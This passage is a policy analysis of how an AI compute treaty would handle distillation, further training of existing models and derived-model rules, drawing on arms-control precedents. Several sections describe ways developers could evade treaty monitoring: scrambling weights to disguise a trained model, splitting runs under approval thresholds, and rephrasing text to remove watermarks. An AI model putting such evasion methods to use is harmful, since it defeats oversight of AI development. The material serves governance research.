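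He also describes distillation as a way for developers short of chips to get "more compute", since the American company's chips generate the training data. The exchanges Anthropic counted supplied little compute. Anthropic does not publish Claude's size, but a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to write 400 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $6 million. They are valuable because a better model wrote them, and a developer cannot get the same benefit by adding more of its own chips to a weaker model.

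Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial, mainly because the best models now need a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained has to generate its own attempts. Generating them takes most of the compute, and another model's answers cannot replace them. He adds that training on a strong model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse, so using them well is a research problem.

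*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives distillation more weight and notes that a teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts. A sum is easy to check, but it takes a very capable grader to judge whether a program still works in every respect after a model has rewritten it in another language. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude for grading. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that these requests supported a live training run, because they were spread over so many accounts.

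CNAS is right that distillation contributes to more of training than just supplying answers to copy. But Lambert's point about chips still holds, because even with a perfect grader, the student model must generate its attempts on its developer's own chips.

CNAS further argues that competitive, technically skilled companies would not invest so much in distillation if it were not worthwhile. This is a convincing argument that distillation is useful, but something that costs a few million dollars can be useful without being the main cause of a company's progress. CNAS also observes that China has few companies selling expert-written data and practice environments for reinforcement learning. It infers that Chinese developers may rely on the outputs of American models instead, but they may equally be making that material themselves.

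Benchmark results are consistent with both explanations. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. CNAS accepts that distillation could produce this pattern, since coding and science skills may be easier to extract, but also that developers with limited resources could produce it by concentrating on skills that sell.

Epoch, whose estimates come closest to measuring the effect, puts the overall compute saving at several-fold. On those estimates, distillation could matter a great deal without being the main cause. The public evidence does not support calling it "the core" of Chinese strategy.

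### Data that would settle it

The cleanest test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. According to CNAS, no outsider can do this because the starting model and the rest of the training data belong to the Chinese developer, the distilled answers are scattered across American companies' records, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

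Researchers could run a smaller version by training two copies of an open base model with the same post-training compute, one with a closed teacher's answers and one without, and testing both on skills the answers covered and skills they did not. CNAS recommends controlled experiments of this general kind but warns that the results may not carry over to much larger runs. For real companies, the most useful missing figure is the share of tokens at each stage of training that came from American models.

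Changes in access could also serve as a rough natural experiment. If American developers blocked most unauthorised use on a known date, and Chinese models then fell further behind only in the skills their developers had been distilling, that would suggest distillation was important. If the lag stayed the same, engineering would be the better explanation. The November chip restrictions complicate the comparison because they could widen the gap at the same time.

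### Answers that nobody can recall

Anthropic argues that distillation undermines chip controls but also strengthens the case for them, since a developer needs advanced chips to use the closed models' answers at scale. The two claims are compatible, because Chinese developers still had to pre-train large base models and run their own reinforcement learning, and a tighter chip limit would have slowed both. Distillation lets them get more from the chips they have, which supports the weak form of the claim about input limits much better than the strong form.

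The case matters for a treaty because it shows that a closed model can spread capability without its weights leaving the developer. The developer can stop serving the model altogether, but partial restrictions are less dependable, since the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted took place while Claude was officially unavailable in China. Lambert thinks that fully preventing distillation is nearly impossible while companies sell general access to their models, and that limits on chip sales would have far more effect.

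Cutting off access also does not remove the answers developers have already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is to pay for one expensive answer and use it repeatedly. At about four bytes per token, 400 billion tokens of text take up 1.6 terabytes, roughly the size of Kimi K3's weights, and the data that trained R1's students would fit on a $10 memory stick. As with weights, inspectors would have trouble proving that every copy was gone. Partial copies would be a bigger problem than with weights, because half of a collection of answers is still good training data, while half of a weight file is useless. A developer can also translate or rephrase the text, as the Shanghai researchers did, so that it no longer matches the original.

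However, stored answers are less useful than a copy of the model, because they cover only the questions that were asked and cannot grade a student model's new attempts. They also have no effect until someone trains a model on them, and a treaty could try to limit that training. One pass through all 400 billion tokens with a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the MIRI draft's limit for post-training. Training on a selection of 20 billion tokens would take a twentieth of that, well under the limit.

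CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's capabilities into its own models, others can distill them from those models. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so if it did train K3 on answers from Fable 5, anyone can already download some of Fable 5's capabilities, and retiring Fable 5 would not change that.

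## Further training of existing models and the rules that count it

Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can train it further to make a better model. The file already contains the results of its costly pre-training, so they pay only for what they add. A cap on training compute can still limit this further training, but only if the cap is low enough and someone counts the right things.

### What further training adds

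Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses abilities it already has. A model trained on a lot of mathematics may still skip the working or answer in the wrong format, and a few thousand examples can correct that. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Anyone who holds the weights can also use fine-tuning to remove the developer's safeguards.

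Reinforcement learning can further improve an existing model. In DeepSeek's first experiment on the way to R1, reinforcement learning alone raised the base version of DeepSeek-V3's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to over 70%. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into generating attempts, grading them and updating the weights.

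DeepSeek put the whole of R1's reasoning training, including that experiment, at 147,000 chip-hours on H800s. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning gets only 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, that gives:

147,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × (0.05 to 0.20) ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP

So a change that turned an ordinary model into a strong reasoner took roughly 1% to 3.5% of the compute that had gone into V3. (The usual estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 as a whole implies a larger figure, but the chip-hours are firmer evidence.)

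Part of the gain from further training comes from longer answers, which cost the owner more each time the model is used. The philosopher Toby Ord considers this cost a serious obstacle to progress. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

A developer can also make an existing model bigger through model expansion, which means copying its weights into part of a larger network, adding untrained weights and continuing training. The larger model then learns faster than it would from a random start. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute. Many of the experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, so the saving for a model with a trillion weights is uncertain.

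### How large the additions have become

R1's reasoning training cost little compared with its base model, but some companies now spend more on further training than the original developer spent on everything. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued the pre-training on a mix of data dominated by code, mostly in sequences of 32,000 tokens and later of up to 256,000. Cursor then briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks before training it with large-scale reinforcement learning. The extra pre-training prepared the model for reinforcement learning. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports that a lower pre-training loss led to better results after that final stage.

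About a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Its successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor says its own training used 85% of Composer 2.5's compute budget, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

These shares can be roughly converted to FLOP. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, lists Kimi K2, which Moonshot used to make K2.5, at 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the shares refer to FLOP, Cursor added about three times that amount for Composer 2 and almost six times that amount for Composer 2.5.

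| Model | Starting weights | Compute added (FLOP) | Addition as a share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 base | 2.6 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 | 1% to 3.5% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | about 9 × 10^24 | 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | about 1.7 × 10^25 | 570% |

The figures for Cursor are probably too low, because Moonshot trained K2 a good deal further to produce K2.5.

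Cursor's further training of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 quadrupled the total compute, but it clearly improved only one of two test scores. The resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with the roughly 51 Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software in several programming languages, it scored 73.7, compared with about 73. The two companies may have used different test software. Composer 2.5 later scored 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute, so it evidently does not expect the old base to be enough.

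Other evidence suggests that post-training takes a growing share of compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to small models and found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of total compute at 50 million weights to about 28% at 680 million. A model with a trillion weights is more than a thousand times larger, so the trend may not hold at that size. The chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base as GPT-4o, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. If they are right, a treaty that banned only new pre-training would not have prevented that progress.

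### What fits under 10^23 FLOP

The MIRI draft does not ignore it. Scher and colleagues classify any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, even if someone continues its pre-training on trillions of tokens, and ban it above 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for new models. The draft's reasoning is that nobody can stop people from using the weights already released, but that governments can stop large modifications. (The nuclear negotiators of the 1970s faced a similar question about upgrades to existing missile launchers.)

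How large a modification fits under the limit depends on the model's active parameters:

| Active parameters | Training tokens that 10^23 FLOP covers |
|---|---|
| 104 billion (Kimi K3) | 160 billion |
| 49 billion | 340 billion |
| 3 billion | 5.6 trillion |

The 340 billion tokens in the middle row are about 80 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Reinforcement learning takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token instead of 6, because the model has to write each token before training on it. With the same compute, the model could still train on about 255 billion tokens of its own attempts. At 10,000 tokens each, that is about 25 million attempts, five times as many as DeepSeek used when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model without distillation.

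The limit allows a lot of training to add new skills to existing models. It would have stopped Composer 2, which exceeded it about 90 times over, but it would probably have allowed R1's reasoning training, or come very close to allowing it. If a treaty with this limit had taken effect when the best open models could not yet reason at length, it would have left room for someone to add that ability.

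The draft also sets the limit per run, and neither its definitions nor its article on training provides for counting successive runs on the same weights together. Inspectors would notice a series of large runs, because each needs their approval. But a run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, and ten runs just below that size add up to about the post-training limit. Requiring developers to add up all training since the agreement would close this gap on paper.

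Someone with an undeclared cluster faces a different limit, the time training takes. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and on its assumptions a cluster of that size would take about 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues call those assumptions realistic but optimistic. Epoch assumes that fine-tuning runs at 15% to 35% of peak 16-bit speed, and at that rate the same chips would need seven to sixteen months. At the lower range Epoch assumes for reinforcement learning, they would need one to four years.

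Memory is another obstacle. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for a model with up to 80 billion weights, while Kimi K3 would need about 45 terabytes. A common workaround, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights, which can stay compressed, and trains a small set of added ones. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reported in 2025 that LoRA matched full training in its reinforcement learning experiments. A group willing to wait could therefore give a very large model a new skill on 16 chips, but could not retrain it the way Cursor did.

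Reinforcement learning also weakens the plan to slow the links between chips so that they can be used only for inference, because generating attempts is inference. In May 2025 the American company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, after training it with reinforcement learning. Contributors around the world generated the attempts on their own machines, and only the updates to the weights needed a tightly connected cluster.

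### How better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

Under a fixed cap on training compute, developers can train more capable models each year as they find better architectures, data and training methods. The MIRI draft assumes that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. That figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), which studied language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper found that the compute needed to predict text to a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over a year, that range corresponds to a fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3.

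*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Epoch researchers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into one scale and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls roughly sixfold a year. The LessWrong post on "catch-up" progress gives a much higher range of 16 to 60 times a year. It compares the training compute of the first model to reach a given benchmark score with that of later models that matched it.

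| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Time until 10^24 FLOP does what 10^25 did at signing |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 15 months |
| LessWrong post | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. Tests of text prediction mainly measure pre-training, while benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which can raise scores a great deal with little compute. Later models may also have learned from the outputs of earlier and larger ones, and no estimate adds the compute used to train those earlier models to the later model's total. Some developers tune their models for the benchmarks. The highest estimates also use data from a short period and from the few models whose compute is public.

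For a treaty, how fast developers catch up to existing abilities matters more than how fast they improve at predicting text, because drafters want to know when someone below the cap could match those abilities. But rapid catching up depends partly on having a better model to learn from, and if a treaty stopped new frontier models, followers would eventually learn all they could from the old ones. Progress seems most likely to be very fast for the first year or two, then slow to closer to three- to sixfold a year.

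Algorithmic progress may be even slower for small training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined the same decade in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that most of the improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. They concluded that small models had improved far more slowly than the headline rate. A low cap would keep developers at the scales where these methods help least. The 10^23 limit depends on how quickly the compute needed to further train a fixed model falls, which none of these studies measures.

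Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps than steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of steady progress. Even at the steady rate, inspectors would have to lower the size threshold for monitoring clusters to a third of its previous level each year to keep the same control. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall below a single H100 in the third year.

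### Restrictions on research

To address this, the draft would restrict research too. The restrictions would cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. A treaty body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which it monitors, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

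To enforce this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Watching them is feasible, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Officials might also detect a secret discovery when somebody tried to use it at scale, because larger training runs would be limited to a list of approved techniques.

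The research ban would probably slow progress considerably, because most researchers want legal jobs and learn from each other's publications. But it would not remove methods already published, such as LoRA and DeepSeek's recipe for reinforcement learning, which are as hard to recall as weights. The approved list would affect only people who submit to inspection. The draft also acknowledges that an AI able to automate much of AI research would break the scheme. Permitted inference on an existing model could then produce the forbidden algorithms, so a treaty would have to control inference as well.

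### How laws count derived models

Existing laws require reports and safety measures rather than bans, but they have the same problem of how to count further training. The European Union's AI Act counts all the compute used to train a model, which under Recital 111, an explanatory passage, includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is large. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that meets the criterion has a provider's duties only for its own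 modification.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data adds very little to a distilled model's total, so it does little to catch distillation. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens that trained R1's students took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train R1. Even if DeepSeek threw away nine answers for each one it kept, the total would stay below a thousandth. The teacher's ability came from its own training, and Pistillo and Villalobos find nothing in the Act that counts that training toward the student's total.

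California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The law has no special rule for distillation. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, classified models more by their origin. It defined even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a "derivative", and treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

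New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 cost a few thousand dollars, so the act would not have covered that model even if R1 had been large enough to count as a frontier model. Lawmakers then reworked the act along the lines of California's law, which has no clause on distilled models. The June 2025 wording is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the act will cover distilled models when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

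Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before most of these rules existed, with the AI Act and a US executive order in mind. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one run or in total. They base this on the scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper. By their reading, results vary by about 1% between runs, so an improvement in a model's loss must be at least about 2% to be clearly real. A 2% improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute, which is 14.4% more.

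The arithmetic is sound for more pre-training of the same kind. It is less useful for reinforcement learning, which made R1 a different sort of model using compute equal to 1% to 3.5% of pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a case in which 0.1% to 1% brought drastic improvements.

Two real modifications show how much the rules differ. The table treats R1's reasoning training as if a separate company, not DeepSeek, had done it.

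| Rule | R1's training on DeepSeek-V3 | Composer 2's training on Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: no post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | At or below the limit | About 90 times over |
| Pistillo and Villalobos: count above 15% of the original | Not counted | Counted |
| EU guidelines: new provider above one-third | Not a new provider | New provider |
| SB 53: total above 10^26 FLOP | Far below | Below |

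All four rules let R1 through, or nearly do. A rule based on a share of the original compute is good at catching companies that retrain a model under another name, but it misses small amounts of training that change what the model can do. A test of the finished model's abilities would catch both, but only after the model exists.

For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for students, which in the EU would mean 10^24 FLOP. They also consider a developer who trains a huge teacher, never releases it, and sells a student that falls just below the threshold. For expanded models, they would lower the EU threshold to between 2 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. All these adjustments require the regulator to know that the model had a teacher or a smaller predecessor.

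### Tracing a model's ancestry

The MIRI draft lets a developer use up to 10^24 FLOP to train a model from random weights, but only a tenth of that to train an existing model further. Developers therefore have an incentive to pass off an existing model as a new one.

At a monitored site, a crude attempt to pass off an already trained model as a new one would fail. A model with random weights assigns nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so with 160,000 possible tokens its loss starts near 12, the natural logarithm of 160,000. A trained model starts far lower, often around 2. Inspectors who can run the first saved version would see the difference at once. To evade this check, a developer could scramble the old weights enough to spoil the output and repair them later in training.

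Researchers have developed tests for whether two models share an origin. Sally Zhu and colleagues, in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), compared the weights and internal activity of 21 open-weight models, or 210 pairs, and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. The tests still worked after long fine-tuning. A second version is designed to withstand deliberate disguise and changes of architecture, and could identify which parts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had reused in a 3-billion-parameter one. This is strong evidence that inspectors can trace copied weights, but they need both models' weights. The draft treaty helps by letting the treaty body demand saved versions of the model from any training run above 10^22 FLOP.

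Results are weaker if inspectors can only ask a model questions. Ivica Nikolić and colleagues, in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), checked whether a suspect model's next-token choices matched those of a possible parent more often than those of unrelated models. In a test on over 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models they flagged were derived from the suspected parent, and they found 80% to 90% of all derived models. This is useful for deciding whom to investigate, but 5% to 10% of accusations would be wrong, which is a high rate for a treaty that allows sanctions. The largest models in the test had 4 billion weights.

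It can be hard to establish from outside whether one model was built from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' weights. Huawei denied it. No statistical test was needed for Composer 2, because users spotted references to Kimi after the launch on 19 March 2026. The next day Moonshot confirmed the connection and said that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

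Comparing weights does not work for detecting distillation from written answers, because the student need not contain any of the teacher's weights. The teacher's developer can watermark its text in advance by slightly favouring certain words in a secret pattern. Tom Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that a student picks up traces of this pattern. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The next year, Leyi Pan and colleagues showed that a trainer could remove the traces by rephrasing the text in a targeted way before training or by correcting the student's output afterwards. Watermark detection also cannot identify training on answers collected from models that did not watermark their text.

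The remaining option is to detect distillation while it happens. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on developers' own figures for compute. None can independently check these figures or find out whether someone has used distillation or fine-tuning to stay under a threshold. Software that monitors power use, network traffic and chip activity can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But researchers achieved this with cooperative cloud providers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to disguise their work.

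Even perfect software of this kind would not detect a model producing training data, because writing answers is inference. A data centre that runs an old model to produce billions of worked solutions looks much like one that serves customers, and the MIRI draft would let it keep running. Inspectors could tell the two apart only by examining what the model writes and where the text goes, which is the more invasive control of inference that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

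## Nuclear agreements and what already existed

Nuclear negotiators also had to deal with existing weapons. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on any limits, each had thousands of warheads, and their agreements had to settle whether they could keep or improve those weapons or had to destroy them.

### SALT I and missiles with more warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an Interim Agreement in May 1972 that froze the number of long-range missile launchers, meaning silos in the ground and tubes on submarines, for five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States kept its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618. The Americans could increase their submarine tubes from 656 to 710, and the Soviets from 740 to 950, if they scrapped older launchers in exchange.

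Neither side had to limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both were working on MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. *SALT II*, the Pentagon's official history from the OSD Historical Office, notes that both sides were also free to modernise. The Soviet Union had 308 silos for its largest missile, the SS-9, which normally carried one warhead. The SS-18 that replaced it could carry up to ten, so the same silos could hold about 3,000 warheads.

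The Pentagon estimated in 1972 that the United States had about 5,700 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,500. *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) reprints the Pentagon's later estimates.

| Date | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| January 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

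Norris and Cochran's own counts are higher throughout, so the trend is more reliable than the totals. MIRVs don't explain all of the growth, because the totals include bomber weapons and the Soviet Union was adding submarine tubes.

An earlier start might have prevented some of this. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* notes that the talks opened in November 1969, a year late, and that during the delay the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years before the Soviet Union did. In April 1970 the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs but not on producing them, while the Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment but not on testing. Each side's proposal would have kept open its own chance to get ahead or catch up, and neither accepted the other's. Stephan Kieninger's working paper *Diverting the Arms Race* calls the American policy Nixon and Kissinger's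 "MIRV mistake".

The Pentagon history concludes that SALT "exacerbated" the arms race. That is hard to prove, because the American MIRV programme was well under way before the two sides signed the agreement. But a cap on launchers gives each side a reason to put more warheads on each one. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) adds that SALT II, the follow-on agreement of 1979, limited MIRVs only moderately.

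The closest match in AI is improving an existing model after a freeze on new ones, much as Cursor improved Kimi K2.5. The original weights correspond to the launcher and the added skills to the extra warheads. Verification is also similar. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile, and inspectors can measure a training run more easily than they can judge what the model learned from it. The MIRI draft limits post-training separately, which avoids SALT I's main omission, at least for large upgrades.

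The comparison is too optimistic in that a factory had to build every MIRV, whereas the owner of an improved model can send the improvement to anyone who has the original. MIRVs could also be removed, and by 2014 the United States had cut its Minuteman III missiles back to one warhead each.

The length of the talks also matters for AI. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the talks between the two countries began in November 1969 and led to a signing on 26 May 1972, 30 months later. Even then, the Department of State (1972) described the Interim Agreement as "limited in scope and time". If the compute needed for a given level of AI ability fell threefold each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, it would fall about 15-fold in 30 months (3^2.5). And if open-weight models stayed four to eight months behind closed ones, then about two years before the talks ended,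 anyone could download a model as good as the best one that existed when they began.

### The INF Treaty and the warheads it spared

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the total at 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

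The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) specifies how to destroy each type of missile system. For a Soviet SS-20, technicians had to burn or blow up the rocket stages and crush the front section. They had to cut the launching equipment at places other than assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together. They also had to remove at least 0.78 metres of the launcher's chassis. An inspector from the other country recorded the items beforehand, and both sides confirmed the result in writing.

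But the protocol let the owner first remove the "nuclear warhead device" and the guidance system. This kept secret designs away from foreign inspectors and let each side reuse valuable material. The United States rebuilt warheads from its Pershing II missiles as bombs for aircraft.

A treaty that destroyed data centres but let developers keep their weights would work much like the INF Treaty, which destroyed missiles but let each side keep the nuclear warheads. Destroying the missiles was worthwhile because a warhead needs something to carry it, and replacing a whole class of missile takes years of design, testing and production that the other side has a good chance of noticing. Weights depend much less on particular equipment. The owner of Mistral Large 4 can move it to another server with enough memory the same day, and AI chips have so many legal uses that no government is likely to destroy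 them all.

The total ban also made violations easy to recognise, because even a single SS-20 was a violation after the deadline. A treaty that banned a named model would have the same advantage against a company selling access to it, but little against a person running it privately. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew over a new Russian missile rather than a return of the old ones.

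### START and the weapons that counted until someone destroyed them

START I, signed in 1991, went further than SALT by cutting the number of launchers. A missile silo or bomber counted against the limits until its owner eliminated or converted it. The treaty's *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that the parties had to use agreed procedures to do this, so declaring a silo closed was not enough. To eliminate a silo, a government had to blow it up to a depth of at least six metres or dig it out to eight, then leave the hole visible to satellites for 90 days. To eliminate a heavy bomber, technicians cut off its tail and wings and cut the fuselage in two.

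New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, kept the principle with simpler procedures and lower limits. The United States converted 56 submarine tubes and 41 B-52 bombers so that they could no longer launch nuclear weapons, and stopped counting them under the treaty. Russia objected that it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible.

The draft training article on the If Anyone Builds It website cites START I as a precedent, and it is a good one for a numerical limit that two rivals can check. But START I limited weapons the parties already had, while the draft's FLOP thresholds apply only to future training. The website also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed the ships to scrap by name. A treaty could also list models by name, but a model, unlike a battleship, can exist in many copies.

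START's methods would suit AI chips better than weights. Inspectors could record a chip's serial number, watch someone crush it and subtract it from a known total, but they would have no known total for copies of a model's weights. The argument over conversion would probably come up again. A developer might ask to keep a dangerous model after training it to refuse certain requests, and its rivals would object that anyone with the weights could undo the change by fine-tuning.

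### The dispute over existing fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In 1993 the United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty to ban producing this material for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, asked the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find terms on which talks could begin.

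The main difficulty for a fissile material cut-off treaty was the material that already existed. UNIDIR's *Fissile Materials* (1999) cites estimates of 250 tonnes of weapons-usable plutonium and 1,700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so these stocks were enough for roughly 90,000 bombs. The treaty's usual name was also contentious because, as UNIDIR (2023) notes, "cut-off" refers to preventing future production and leaves open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks.

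Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt wanted the negotiating mandate to mention stocks explicitly, according to the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.8* (1995). The best argument for their position is that a ban on production alone would barely affect the established nuclear powers, because they had already made more material than they needed and most had stopped producing it. Countries with small stocks would lose the chance to catch up, which matters particularly to Pakistan because it believes India has more material.

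The five recognised nuclear powers and India replied that the General Assembly had reached consensus only on future production. Earlier resolutions that included stocks had passed by large majorities but never by consensus. Another argument for a narrower treaty was practical, since governments could conclude it sooner and would not have to reveal how much material their arsenals contained. The Acronym Institute reports that most countries thought the talks should consider stocks but feared that insisting on this would prevent any talks.

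Shannon (1995), in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations*, proposed a mandate that mentioned only a ban on producing fissile material. He recorded that some delegations thought this covered only future production, some thought it included past production, and others also wanted to discuss how countries manage the material. The delegations agreed that the mandate "does not preclude" anyone from raising these subjects. This won consensus on starting talks but postponed the disagreement.

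The Conference set up a negotiating committee in 1998, but it met for only a few weeks. IPFM (2009), a group of independent nuclear experts, still named verification and existing stocks as the two most contentious issues. It wrote "Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty", with brackets, to avoid taking sides. Pakistan has since been the main country blocking talks. Stocks only partly explain the deadlock, which also came from other disputes, including Chinese demands for parallel talks on weapons in space.

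A ban on new AI training would leave developers with the weights they already have, just as a cut-off in fissile material production would leave states with their existing stocks. A government whose companies have weaker models could object, as Pakistan has to the cut-off, that a freeze favours whoever is ahead when it takes effect. An AI treaty could therefore stall over existing models before anyone has worked out how to verify a limit on them.

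Governments can account for and reduce stocks of fissile material better than they can copies of a trained model. When the United States published its plutonium records in 1996, it could not account for 2.8 tonnes, enough for about 350 bombs. But that was only about 2.5% of all the plutonium it had acquired, whereas nobody can calculate what share of a model's copies is missing. Russia also reduced its stock of highly enriched uranium between 1993 and 2013 by diluting 500 tonnes from its weapons programme, which American power stations used as fuel.

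Negotiators could equalize existing AI models much more easily than stocks of plutonium, because the country that is ahead could give its rival a copy of its weights and still keep its own. But that country would give up its lead, and more people would have access to the weights.

### Whether people can forget how to build a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". Many people think this is impossible, because a country that gave up all its bombs and fissile material would still know how to make them. MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which they learn by practice and from each other. If designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, and the designers die without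 training successors, later designers could not simply follow the old documents and would have to reinvent some of what was lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that two generations without design work might be long enough for this to happen.

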